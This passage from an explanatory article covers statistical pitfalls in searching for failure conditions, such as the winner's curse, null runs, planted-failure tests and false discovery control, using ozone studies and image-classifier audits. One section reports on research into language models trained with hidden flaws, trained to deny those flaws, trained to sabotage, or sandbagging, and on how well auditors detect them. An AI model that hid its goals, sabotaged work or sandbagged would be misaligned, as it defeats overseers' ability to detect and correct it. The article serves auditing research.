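where q is the 95th percentile of X₁ and ε is a very small amount of noise, with a variance of 0.00125. X₃ does not appear, so it has no effect. The largest term is close to zero unless X₁ is near or above its 95th percentile. For most cases, a higher X₁ slightly lowers the response, but at the top of its range it can raise it by several units, depending on X₅. An analyst who studied only typical cases would get the effect of X₁ the wrong way round.

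The team compared six models, none of which matched the formula exactly:

| Model | Variables | γ on all the data | Cross-validated γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄, X₅ | 0.4930 | 0.5052 |
| M2 | M1 without X₃ | 0.4950 | 0.5017 |
| M3 | M1 without X₂ | 0.5125 | 0.5240 |
| M4 | M1 without X₁ | 0.6053 | 0.6196 |
| M5 | M2 plus X₁ × X₅ | 0.4603 | 0.4703 |
| M6 | M5 plus X₂² | 0.4060 | 0.4120 |

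Dropping the useless X₃ made the fit slightly worse, from 0.4930 to 0.4950, but improved the cross-validated score from 0.5052 to 0.5017. The team took this as evidence that cross-validation protects against overfitting. The result fits that claim, but the improvement is only 0.0035, comes from one simulated data set, and has no margin of error. Dropping X₁, by comparison, made the cross-validated score worse by 0.114. There was also little overfitting to begin with. With 5,000 cases and at most six weights to set, the cross-validated score was never more than 0.015 worse than the fitted one.

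The harder test added 100 variables of pure random noise. These are *decoys*, made-up candidates with no real link to the outcome, which show what a search picks up by chance. With the five original variables, the interaction and the square, the program had 107 candidates, from which one can choose six in about 1.8 billion ways. The team ran eight searches from random starting points for a limited time. The three best models were:

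| Model | Real drivers | Decoys | Cross-validated γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best found | X₁, X₄, X₁ × X₅, X₂² | 15th and 98th variables | 0.4253 |
| Second | the same four | 66th and 79th | 0.4264 |
| Third | the same four | 9th and 84th | 0.4271 |

All three models contain the main causes of extreme responses, including the interaction that matters only at the extremes. Finding that interaction is a success, since plots of the response against each variable did not reveal it. But a third of the variables in each model are decoys. M6 replaces the decoys with the plain X₂ and X₅ terms, which the searches had missed, and its score of 0.4120 is clearly better. The article gives no score for the four real drivers alone. The decoys may have improved the score by chance, or the searches may have run out of time before removing them.

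Comparing several models separated the drivers from the decoys better than cross-validation did. The three models contained ten different variables, six of them decoys, but the four variables common to all three were all real drivers. Keeping only the shared variables could still fail, because all eight searches used the same 5,000 cases. If one decoy had happened to be high in many of the extreme cases, several searches could have found it, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

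### Atlanta and Charlotte

Ozone levels fell during the study period, so the team converted each day's ozone to the common scale using the distribution for that day's four-year block. Whether a day counted as extreme therefore depended on how it compared with other days in the same block. The team then searched in three stages, each building on the results of the last.

| Stage | Size of the search | Best score, Atlanta | Best score, Charlotte |
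|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four variables | about 10,000 models | 0.5398 | 0.5452 |
| Four core variables plus up to four more | 534 models | 0.5046 | 0.5412 |
| Automated search with interactions | 640 runs per city | 0.4812 | 0.5085 |

At the first stage, Russell and colleagues fitted every model that did not combine highly correlated variables. The same four variables ranked highest in both cities: high temperature, low wind speed, strong sunlight and no rain. The first three were well known, but earlier work had found that rain has little effect on ozone levels. The team suggest that rain may prevent the most extreme ozone days while hardly changing the average.

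They kept these four as the core of every later model. They also revised the list of candidates, for example by constructing a new cloud variable uncorrelated with sunlight. In Atlanta, adding further variables improved the score by 0.035, and all five of the best models included the minimum height of the planetary boundary layer, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. In Charlotte, the improvement was only 0.004, and few of the best models included that height. The height of the troposphere, the much deeper layer in which weather occurs, had a positive weight in the best Atlanta model and a negative weight in the best Charlotte model. The team plausibly attribute this difference to the other variables in the models, but that dependence makes the weights hard to interpret.

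The final stage allowed 92 interactions, 77 between continuous variables and 15 with rain, which gives over 700 million possible sets of six. The automated search improved the best score by 0.023 in Atlanta and 0.033 in Charlotte. Boundary-layer height now appeared in all five of Charlotte's best models, often in an interaction with wind speed or sunlight.

The individual weights were very uncertain. The team estimated their standard errors with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing data and refits the weights on each. In Atlanta's best four-variable model, the weight for sunlight was 0.53 with a standard error of 0.64, and the weight for temperature was 0.45 with a standard error of 0.25. Only rain had a clear effect, at −5.82 with a standard error of 0.20. In the best second-stage models for both cities, all four added variables had standard errors larger than their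 weights. The additions may still have been useful, because variables that rise and fall together can have uncertain weights even if they matter as a group. The standard errors also apply only to the model the search had already chosen, so they leave out the possibility that new data would have led to a different one.

Russell and colleagues were not overly concerned about the large errors because they were looking for variables to investigate further, not proposing a definitive model. For the same reason, they gave the chemists a list of possible contributing factors instead of one winner. But they also wrote that cross-validation "should protect us from identifying irrelevant covariates" (explanatory variables). Their own simulation contradicts this, because each of its three best models included two irrelevant variables.

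### The seven checks

The study used seven checks on its findings, spread over the simulation and the two cities:

| Check | What the team did | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | Scored each model on cases that had not set its weights | Weights that fit chance patterns |
| Planted drivers | Wrote a response with known causes | A search that misses real causes |
| Noise variables | Added 100 decoys | A search that accepts irrelevant variables |
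| Several top models | Looked for what the best models had in common | Trust in details peculiar to one winner |
| A second city | Repeated the procedure in Charlotte | A pattern peculiar to one place |
| Bootstrap errors | Fitted the weights again on resampled data | Weights too uncertain to interpret |
| Threshold sensitivity | Doubled and halved σ in the simulation | Results that depend on an arbitrary setting |

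Changing σ barely changed the estimated weights. This is a narrow test because σ controls only how gradual the threshold is. With r₀ at 40, doubling σ mainly affects cases whose sums lie between about 35 and 45. Moving the threshold itself, say from the top 5% of days to the top 2%, would have tested a more important choice.

### Does the method resist overfitting?

Russell and colleagues conclude from the simulation that their method "resists overfitting". Their evidence supports this for the weights of a given model, but is much weaker for the search over models, where the winner's curse arises.

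One reason is that the planted signal was strong. The random noise in the response had a standard deviation of about 0.035, while the largest term could add up to 6, so the real drivers had a large advantage over any decoy. Extreme ozone also depends on things missing from the weather data, such as daily emissions, and the best model for the real cities had a γ of 0.48, compared with 0.41 for M6. The simulation does not show how the search would behave if the real drivers were only slightly better than the luckiest decoys.

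The study also lacked a *null run*, which repeats the whole search on outcomes made unrelated to the candidates, so that every finding is false. The team could have shuffled the ozone readings among the days and searched again. The best score from the shuffled data would have shown how much improvement luck alone can produce. Without it, one cannot judge whether Charlotte's gain of 0.004 at the second stage is more than luck. As a rough guide, if the values for 200 extreme days were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average would have a standard error of 0.02. Differences between models are less noisy, because the models share most of their extreme days, but 0.004 is still very small.

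The winner's curse also affects the reported scores, because each is among the lowest of a great many cross-validated scores. Cross-validation fitted the weights without the held-out days, but every day still influenced which variables the program chose. In an AI audit, all of these days would count as search data rather than fresh data.

*Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (Cory-Wright and Gómez, 2025) collects examples of how large this effect can be. In one, researchers chose among 100,000 classifiers for data with random labels, so no classifier could do better than 50% error in the long run. The chosen classifiers had an average cross-validated error of 16.8%. In another, a classifier for sonar signals had a cross-validated error of 3% but an error of 25% on new data.

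These are extreme cases, but the problem also appeared in ordinary use. On 13 real data sets, Cory-Wright and Gómez used cross-validation to tune sparse regression, which predicts an outcome from a small set of variables. The selected models' cross-validated error was on average 12.3% below their error on test data. This result is probably their closest to the ozone search, although they measured average squared error rather than agreement at the extremes. There is no reason to think that the ozone scores are free of this bias, but it would be wrong to add 12% to them.

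One can reply that a biased score does no harm if it is used only to rank models. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, take this view of searches for the best settings of a learning algorithm. What matters to them is whether the search passes over a better candidate that it had already found. They call this overtuning, and measure it as

overtuning = (true error of the final choice) − (lowest true error among the current and earlier leaders)

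The study then divides the loss between the search's best and final results by the largest improvement over the starting point. A search that begins at 20% error, reaches 15% and ends at 16% has lost a fifth of its largest improvement.

Schneider and colleagues calculated this for seven public collections of searches, excluding runs that had barely improved on their starting point. About 60% of the remaining runs lost nothing, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the gain. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first setting tried. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two others had some in more than half of their runs. So a search that minimises a noisy score usually still finds a good setting, but sometimes it chooses one that is worse than the first it tried.

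This reply works fairly well for the ozone study, which aimed to produce leads. It works less well for a report that gives a failure rate, because readers will use the number itself. It also does not rule out irrelevant variables, since a model can make excellent predictions and still include two decoys.

The simulation could not settle how prone the search was to overfitting, because the search did not optimize the cross-validated score very hard. If it had badly overfitted that score, it would probably have found a model with decoys that scored better than M6, which was close to the truth. Its best score was 0.4253, worse than M6's 0.4120 (lower is better). It may be that no combination of decoys can beat the real drivers, or just that eight short searches did not find one. A longer search would have been a better test, and it would also have had more chances to find a model that scored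 well by luck.

The standard remedy is nested cross-validation. The analyst sets one fold aside, runs the entire search on the other nine, and scores the winner on the fold set aside. Repeating this for every fold gives an estimate that the choice of variables has not influenced. Cory-Wright and Gómez use such an outer loop, together with a rule that favours models that change little when part of the training data is removed. For sparse regression, this combination moved the error estimate from 12.3% below the test error to 5.8% above it. In the ozone study, nested cross-validation would have required running each search ten times, and the project already needed a supercomputer.

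Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, propose a correction that needs no further model fitting. For each fold, they subtract the lowest error of any candidate from the chosen model's error. They then add the average of these differences to the reported error. The correction is only approximate. With ten folds, it would be about twice the true bias if all the candidates were equally good and their errors independent, because scores on a single fold vary more than averages over ten.

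Neither remedy would deal with the team's random assignment of days to folds, which is a problem because neighbouring days are alike. Brown-Steiner, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of High-ozone Events Using GAM, SMOTE, and Tail Dependence Approaches*, found that the performance of their ozone models fell by roughly half when they left out the previous day's ozone. With ten random folds, there is a 99% chance that at least one of a day's two neighbours is among the days used to set the weights, so the held-out days are not really new. If a typical episode lasts three days, 200 extreme days amount to fewer than 70 episodes, and random assignment will split most of these across several folds.

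The effect on any one model is probably modest, because a handful of weights is too few to fit individual days. The effect on the choice among thousands of models may be larger, since a variable that was unusual during a few long episodes can seem useful in nearly every fold. The simulation could not have shown this, because its 5,000 cases were independent. Holding out whole years would have been a simple improvement.

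### Evidence from other places

Charlotte is the closest the study comes to a test on new data. The same set of four variables ranked first among about 10,000 models in both cities, which would be very unlikely if the ranking were only noise. But the two results are not fully independent. The team chose the cities partly because they are close together, and the records cover the same years, so one spell of hot, still weather could produce extreme days in both. The cities agreed less well on some details, such as boundary-layer height at the second stage. These differences could reflect local conditions or chance, and two cities are too few to tell which.

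In a second paper, Russell, Cooley and colleagues (2016) applied the same kind of model to 160 air-quality stations in the Southeast and Mid-Atlantic United States. They found that temperature mattered more for extreme ozone in the north of this area and low humidity more in the south. Combining many stations also helps reduce the large standard errors that the team had given as a reason to look beyond single cities.

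In another follow-up, *Observed and Predicted Sensitivities of Extreme Surface Ozone to Meteorological Drivers*, Fix, Cooley and colleagues (2018) used the method as intended, comparing measurements from three US cities with the output of a detailed chemistry model. Extreme ozone responded to the weather substantially differently in the two. This shows that the approach can help chemists find where their models go wrong, but it does not validate the original list of variables.

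The least favourable evidence comes from Texas, where Brown-Steiner and colleagues, including Russell, tested the method on ozone data from El Paso and Houston for 2005 to 2019. They used it to choose variables for a prediction model and compared it with several other selection methods. All of the methods did better than picking variables at random, but none was clearly better than the rest, and many different sets of variables predicted ozone equally well. They also reported that the method needed careful tuning at each site, especially in the choice of threshold.

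The Texas results make it harder to treat the variables in any one winning set as a finding, though they do not refute the 2016 study, whose original aim was not prediction. Many of the weather variables are highly correlated, so a search that must choose between two nearly interchangeable ones may pick either, and it could leave out the one that drives the ozone.

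## What can be learned from failures planted in advance?

No list of the true causes of extreme ozone exists, so nobody can check the weather variables chosen in Atlanta against one. An auditor of a deployed AI system has the same problem. One way around this is to plant a failure with a known cause in a simulation or a model, run the search, and compare its report with the known cause. The ozone team did this in its simulation.

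Suppose an auditor plants three failure conditions and the search reports five conditions, two of which match planted ones. The search found two of the planted conditions, missed one and reported three false ones. Its *discovery rate* is 2 in 3, and 3 in 5 of its reports are false. The *false discovery rate* is the average share of false reports over many such audits.

An auditor can calculate the discovery rate knowing only which failures were planted, but calculating the false discovery rate also requires knowing everything else that is wrong with the system. If a search correctly reports a weakness that nobody planted, the auditor would count it as a false discovery. So an auditor can calculate the false discovery rate only if the system has no failure conditions besides the planted ones, which in practice means using an artificial system.

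### Blind spots in synthetic images

Plumb and colleagues built such a system, SpotCheck, in 2022. It tests tools that look for an image classifier's blind spots, which are recognisable kinds of image on which the classifier does much worse. A program draws simple pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text in different sizes, colours and textures, and the classifier has to tell whether each picture contains a square. To plant a blind spot, the team mislabelled every training picture of a certain kind. For example, if every picture with both a square and a circle is mislabelled, the classifier learns to miss squares that appear with circles.

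The team generated 100 combinations of data set and classifier, each with one to three blind spots. The classifiers were right on about 99% of pictures outside the blind spots and on almost none inside them, so they had no other important blind spots.

Each of four tools could then return up to ten groups of pictures per classifier. A group counted as correct if at least 80% of its pictures belonged to one blind spot. A blind spot counted as found if the correct groups together covered at least 80% of it. The second rule is there because a tool might return only "zebras with people" when the blind spot is all zebras. The last column of the table gives results from a follow-up on photographs.

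| Tool | Blind spots found, synthetic images | False discovery rate, synthetic images | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot (the team's own) | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The low false discovery rates leave out many of the groups a user would see. Plumb and colleagues counted false groups only among the top ones needed to calculate the discovery rate, and they excluded every classifier for which a tool had found nothing. They had sensible reasons for both choices, since they deliberately asked for more groups than there were blind spots. Still, a user who receives a list of ten groups can't conclude that 2% to 9% of them are false, and the excluded cases are the ones where a list is most likely to mislead.

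When a classifier had more blind spots, all four tools found a smaller share of them and their false discovery rates rose. Many of the errors came from merging two blind spots into one group. Under the 80% rule, an even mixture of two real blind spots counts as a false discovery, even though the classifier gets every picture in it wrong. All the tools except Spotlight also did worse on more narrowly defined blind spots.

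### Photographs, X-rays and brain recordings

In the follow-up, Plumb and colleagues used 100,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of images with labelled objects. They again used wrong labels to plant blind spots, such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". Although they relaxed both thresholds from 80% to 50%, every tool found far fewer blind spots than before. Spotlight's rate fell from 79% to 14%, below Domino's.

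The team could not calculate a false discovery rate here, because a classifier trained on photographs probably has weaknesses the team did not plant. Planting was also less reliable, with the classifier learning all the intended blind spots in only 65 of 90 attempts. It was less likely to learn narrow blind spots when the team planted several at once. Without checking that the classifier had learned each blind spot, the team would count a tool as having missed weaknesses that didn't exist.

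Eyuboglu and colleagues had already tested Domino on a larger scale, in 1,235 settings based on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted weaknesses with three causes known from practice. Some kinds of case were rare in the training data, some had unreliable labels, and some settings let the model rely on a misleading clue, such as a chest tube when diagnosing a collapsed lung. Domino found 36% of the planted groups, while the best earlier tool found less than a quarter.

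Some of these settings used real trained models. In others, the team simulated a model's predictions and scattered the errors outside the planted group at random, so there was probably nothing else to find. Even there, a tool could return any number of meaningless groups without lowering its main score. The score was calculated by taking the ten cases most typical of each returned group, finding what share belonged to the planted group, and keeping the highest share. *GH-ESD* reports that earlier work mostly uses this kind of score, because tools split and merge groups in ways that make it hard to decide what counts as found.

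Domino found 64% of the planted failures in the synthetic pictures, 38% in the photographs and 36% in its own team's test. The matching rules differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they show that a tool's discovery rate depends on what the researchers planted and how they scored the results.

### Language models with planted flaws

Researchers now train language models to have a hidden flaw and test whether an auditor can find it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies of biology. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 of them for *AuditBench* from the open 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing references on AI safety or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise.

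The team planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 40,000 invented documents that describe it and others on sample conversations that show it. It then used two methods, one more effective than the other, to train the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and ended each investigation with ten guesses.

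The agent identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool has a helper model write many text openings, which the target continues as plain text outside any conversation. How the team planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents, the easiest kind, and in 22.2% on models trained on conversations, the hardest. The text-continuation tool reached 86.6% on the document-trained models, probably because continuing a document resembles the training that planted the behaviour.

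Three features of the scoring probably make these rates look better than an auditor could expect in practice. A run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a full success, so the rates don't measure how often an agent reports behaviours that aren't there. The results also cover all 14 behaviours, including six that the team had used to tune its tools. Finally, the classifier graded guesses on whether they described the behaviour, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent can measure how often the behaviour occurs. An earlier test in Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, in which a red-teaming agent found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, also counted hits.

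Sheshadri and colleagues could not have calculated an accurate false discovery rate, because they did not remove the quirks that Llama already had. An easier check is to include models with no planted flaw and count how often the auditor flags them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, and the auditors wrongly flagged all three harmless models in the first phase.

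Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) give a clearer measurement in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. A language model acting as auditor read a sample of another model's answers and, without a list of possible flaws to choose from, either described a hidden flaw or concluded that there was none. Under a prompt that forbade the tested model to deny having a hidden goal, the auditor needed 20 answers from a model with a planted flaw to identify at least the flaw's topic in 80% of trials. Under the same prompt, it correctly cleared an unmodified Llama model in only 8% of trials, and it usually described an invented goal of maximising user engagement. Two gentler prompts raised correct clearances to 49% and 53%. Prasanna and colleagues point out that the invented goal was vague and could fit most models, so a careful reader might discount it. But someone who saw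 only the 80% figure would have far too much confidence in this auditor.

Background misbehaviour can also hide a real flaw. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test at Anthropic with three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually recognised sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of them, many with unrelated misbehaviour, hid the evidence. The saboteurs would have stood out on their average scores if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones.

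### Strong plants make easy tests

SpotCheck's classifiers failed almost every time inside a blind spot and about 1% of the time outside it. A real condition might raise the rate of a rare failure from 2% to 10%. That increase would be much harder to detect, but it would matter a great deal if the failure were a tenfold overdose.

In the earlier example, all 200 conditions had a true failure rate of 2%. The table shows how often one condition has more failures than any other when its true rate is higher and the other 199 stay at 2%.

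| True failure rate of the planted condition | 50 inputs per condition | 200 inputs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 38% |
| 10% | 47% | 99% |
| 20% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With 50 inputs and a planted rate of 10%, the search ranks the planted condition first, without a tie, in only 47% of runs. The planted condition ties for first in another 18%, and a condition with nothing wrong with it ranks first in the remaining 35%. A test that uses only plants like SpotCheck's would give this search a perfect score, but would not show how it performs in the range where its success rate climbs from 7% to 96%.

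Even when the search ranks the planted condition first with no ties, the winner's curse raises its measured failure rate to 13.4% on average, compared with a true rate of 10%. A planted test can measure this bias directly because the auditor knows the true rate. Tests that record only whether the search found the planted condition do not measure the bias.

Researchers often have good reasons to choose strong failures to plant. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test whether a model learns a behaviour unusually quickly if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. Before the experiment, they checked whether 13 AuditBench models, built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, actually had their planted flaws. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and at a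 rate clearly more than 20 percentage points above the original model's.

Only seven of the 13 planted flaws passed the check that the planting had worked. The method then distinguished all seven flawed models from the original. The check was worthwhile because, if the method had missed one of the other six, the reason might have been that the flaw was poorly planted. But the check also removed the weak flaws, including a subtle preference for Russian interests and a tendency towards self-promotion, so the seven-out-of-seven result applies only to strong flaws.

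The way researchers plant a flaw can affect the result of an audit even if the flaw is equally strong. *Pando* (2026) trains language models to follow a known decision rule, for example on whether to buy a car, and tests whether an agent can predict the model's decisions on new inputs. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, took 80 of these models and planted the same rules again with a different training method. The original training had damaged the models' ability to hold a general conversation, and the new method mostly avoided this. Where general ability recovered most, one of the nine auditing tools tended to get better at identifying the rule. Researchers who test a tool on damaged models could therefore underrate it. Planting a flaw can also make it easier to find, because narrow training can leave obvious traces inside a model that a naturally arising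 flaw might not.

### A more demanding test

A better test would include plants that the search should sometimes miss. For the leaflet assistant, an auditor might vary these properties:

| Property | Possible range | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the condition | 30 to 400 questions | Small conditions dominate the ranking or never appear |
| Failure rate elsewhere | 0.2% to 5% | The search works only for common failures |
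| Strength | 2 to 20 times the rate elsewhere | The search finds only glaring problems |
| Overlap | 0% to 80% of cases shared with a harmless condition | The search blames the harmless condition |
| Number of plants | 0 to 5 | The search merges problems or invents them |

Planting failures for a slice search doesn't require training a model. The auditor can take the existing 4,000 questions and shuffle the recorded failures among them, which removes any real pattern. They then choose a condition, such as "the medicine is for children", and mark each answer that meets it as a failure with a probability of, say, 10%. The planted condition is now the only real one, so the auditor can calculate both rates. The procedure is quick enough to run thousands of times, which helps because small tests are imprecise. A search that finds all 20 planted conditions in a test could still have a true miss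 rate of up to 14%.

Red teaming needs a system that responds to new prompts, so the auditor can't plant failures by changing old records. The auditor could instead put a small program between the assistant and the search that multiplies the dose by ten in 10% of answers about children's medicines. This sets the strength of the planted failure exactly, but the assistant's own failures remain, so a report that doesn't match a planted failure may still be true.

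Some flaws have to be part of the model itself, and Wang and colleagues offer a way to adjust their strength. They blend the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

At q = 1 the model has the full planted behaviour, and at q = 0 it has none. Wang and colleagues use the blend to preserve the model's general abilities, but an auditor could also use it to produce a series of progressively weaker flaws. The auditor would have to measure each flaw, because the failure rate may not fall in proportion to q. Wang and colleagues measure flaws by comparing pairs of question sets that differ only in the trigger. In one of their examples, a medical model favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. A high rate of that diagnosis with the trigger and a low rate without it shows that the flaw depends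 on the patient's sex.

The auditor should vary the properties of the planted failures independently. In the photograph experiment, classifiers with more blind spots also tended to have broader ones, because attempts to plant narrow ones had often failed. Plumb and colleagues needed another set of classifiers, with one property held fixed, to separate the two effects.

Conditions can also differ in form. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) plants 351 mechanisms of seven kinds in simulated data. Some take effect only above a threshold, some only in one subgroup, and some reverse direction depending on a second variable. These mechanisms are much more varied than "every picture of this kind fails". But the paper's data sets contain one to ten million observations, so chance affects the results much less than in an audit with 50 cases per condition. An auditor could plant a similar variety of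 mechanisms in data with a realistic number of cases.

The auditor also has to fix the matching rule and the search's settings before the test. Plumb and colleagues tuned each tool on 20 extra classifiers with known blind spots, which nobody can do for a deployed system. They also found that two settings of one tool performed almost equally well on average but differed markedly at finding broad and narrow blind spots, so a planted test of one setting is weak evidence about a real audit that uses another.

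### From the search to a particular finding

Planted failures also work well for testing the search method in an AI audit, provided they resemble the failures the auditor is worried about. They are especially useful for interpreting a search that finds nothing. If the search usually misses planted conditions that raise the failure rate from 2% to 10% in groups of 50 cases, finding nothing is little evidence that the system is free of such conditions. In simulations by Repantis and colleagues, the true gap in error rates had to be roughly 36 to 47 percentage points for their procedure to confirm a planted pattern about 80% of the time.

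A test with planted failures cannot give the probability that a particular finding is real, because that also depends on how common such failures are in deployed systems, which nobody knows. Suppose a search finds the failure in 80% of flawed systems, reports nothing false about them, and reports a false condition in 20% of sound systems. If half of all systems are flawed, 80% of its reports are true. If 1 system in 20 is flawed, only 17% are true. The test results would be the same in both cases, because the researchers decide how many of the test systems are flawed.

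Real failures may also differ from planted ones in ways nobody thought to vary. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether blind spots made with wrong labels resemble natural ones, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose flaws arise more diffusely. Planted tests could show that the search on the leaflet assistant usually finds conditions as strong as "two or more tables" and estimates their failure rates roughly correctly, but not that the tables finding itself is correct, because that depends on how the assistant handles real leaflets.

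## How can one tell what a search would find by chance?

The tables finding therefore needs its own test of how often the same search, on the same leaflets, would find something as bad by chance. In a null run, the auditor shuffles the failures among the leaflets and repeats the whole search. With less work, the auditor can instead add decoys, which are meaningless conditions, to the real ones and see how high the decoys score.

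### Shuffling the failures

The leaflet log has 4,000 rows, one per question, and 49 of them record extreme failures. For a null run, the auditor shuffles the column that records failures and leaves the other columns alone. The log still contains 49 failures and 60 questions about leaflets with two or more tables, and those leaflets still tend to be long. But the failures are now in random rows, so every condition the search reports is false.

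The auditor runs the search on the shuffled log, notes the score of the worst condition, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. Statisticians call the comparison *max-T*, because it uses the maximum test score from each shuffle. The p-value of the real result is

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose worst condition scores at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The extra 1 counts the real log as one of the possible arrangements, so p is never zero. If the auditor reports only results with p at or below 5%, they will report something in at most 5% of audits where there is nothing to find.

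This comparison is fair because it compares the worst condition in the real log with the worst conditions in the shuffled logs, not with a typical condition. The auditor doesn't need to estimate an effective number of candidates, since the candidate conditions overlap in the shuffled log just as they do in the real one. But each rerun has to include every step that used the failures, such as choosing a cut-off of two tables instead of three. Otherwise the real search has more chances to find a strong result by luck than the null runs do. If a language model proposes conditions after reading the failed answers, it may detect that many "failures" in the shuffled log are correct answers, so the auditor should give it only the inputs in both the real search and the null runs.

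In the example with 200 conditions, 50 inputs each and a true failure rate of 2% throughout, the worst condition has six or more failures in 9% of searches and seven or more in 1.2%. The 5% bar is therefore seven failures in 50. A condition with a true failure rate of 10% would reach that bar only 23% of the time. With 200 inputs per condition, the bar would be 13 failures, and the same condition would reach it 97% of the time. Under the same assumptions as before, the bar for the leaflets would be six failures, and the tables condition had nine.

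Passing the threshold supports the claim that a condition is worse than the rest, but it does not correct the condition's measured failure rate. A high threshold makes the overestimate known as the winner's curse larger, because a condition with a low true rate passes only if it happens to fail unusually often in the test. When the condition with a true rate of 10% reaches seven failures, its measured rate averages 16%.

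Raw failure rates are a poor way to compare conditions of different sizes. Suppose the list also includes 100 conditions with only 20 cases each. In about half of all shuffles, at least one of them will show a failure rate of 15% or more. A condition with 40 failures in 400 cases (10%) then falls below the bar, even though chance would produce only about 8 failures. The auditor can avoid this by scoring each condition by how improbable its failure count is for its size.

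Shuffling also assumes that, without a real pattern, any two rows could have swapped outcomes. This assumption fails when several rows are questions about the same leaflet. If the assistant misreads a badly scanned leaflet and gets nine questions about it wrong, shuffling the rows scatters those nine failures, so the original cluster seems too large to be chance. The auditor should shuffle whole leaflets, keeping each leaflet's outcomes together.

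Null tests can also expose a badly tuned tool. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, ran SliceLine on simulated essay scores with five yes/no features, none of which affected the errors. At a setting chosen for high sensitivity, SliceLine reported a problem in 94% of data sets with 100 cases, 76% with 200, 26% with 500 and 3% with 1,000. At its default setting, it never reported anything, even when there was a real effect. A user can't work out these false-alarm rates from the settings alone, so they need null runs on data the same size as their own.

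### Accepting a share of false findings

Max-T protects against even one false report. An auditor who plans to investigate every reported condition may accept a few false ones in exchange for missing fewer real ones. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which limits the false discovery rate. The auditor calculates a separate p-value for each of the L conditions, sorts them from lowest to highest, and finds the last position r at which

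p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ q × r / L

The auditor then reports the first r conditions. If all the conditions were meaningless, about L × p of them would have a p-value of p or lower. Dividing that number by r gives the estimated share of false findings among the r reported, and the rule keeps this estimate at or below q, the false discovery rate the auditor will accept.

For the same 200 conditions with q at 10%, a condition with six failures has a p-value just under 0.0005 against a 2% failure rate, so it passes even if no other condition does. A condition with five failures has a p-value of about 0.003, so it passes only if at least seven conditions have five or more. A lone condition with a true rate of 10% passes 38% of the time, compared with 23% under max-T. But when there is nothing to find, 9% of searches flag at least one condition, compared with 1.2% under max-T.

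### Decoys in JANUS

Repantis and colleagues built their procedure, JANUS, around decoys. JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes/no conditions and divides the cases into search data and held-out data. For each condition, it calculates the *lift*, the error rate inside the condition minus the error rate outside it. To make a decoy, it picks a real condition and shuffles its yes/no labels among the cases, so the decoy covers as many cases as the original but has no link to the errors.

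With L real conditions and K decoys, JANUS estimates the share of false findings at any bar as

estimated false share = (L/K) × (decoys that pass) / (real conditions that pass)

The method sets the bar as low as it can while keeping the estimated share of passing conditions that passed by chance at or below 10%. Suppose six of 10 real conditions pass, along with eight of 200 decoys. Since 4% of the decoys pass, about 0.4 of the 10 real conditions should pass by chance, which is 7% of the six that passed. The method then tests the passing conditions on held-out data, where the lift must have the same sign as in the search data and be at least 10 percentage points, with enough cases both inside and outside the condition.

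The decoys don't preserve the overlaps between real conditions, because the program shuffles each one separately. The average number that pass by chance stays the same, since it is a sum over the conditions taken one at a time. But the highest score that any condition reaches by chance depends on the overlaps, so max-T needs a shuffle of the errors instead.

Repantis and colleagues tried JANUS on three sets of answers from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The first set came from their controlled test with 160 questions about linked tables. In the harder questions, the model had to go from a project to its vendor, then to a subsidiary, and then to a renewal code. In one recorded error, it stopped after the first step and returned the vendor's key. The ten conditions on the list were five features the team had built into the questions and five combinations of those features. Six of the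 ten passed both stages.

| Confirmed condition | Lift in search data (points) | Lift in held-out data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain and indirect question | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question and confusingly similar rows | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain and confusingly similar rows | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain and flattened tables | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the end of the tables | −25 | −30 |

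The three largest lifts all shrank by 10 to 19 points on the held-out data, as the winner's curse predicts. The three smaller ones grew by varying amounts, which shows how noisy estimates from 80 held-out questions are. The last condition was associated with fewer errors. When the team split the same answers in 200 other ways, JANUS confirmed the long-chain condition every time but the late-rows condition only 144 times.

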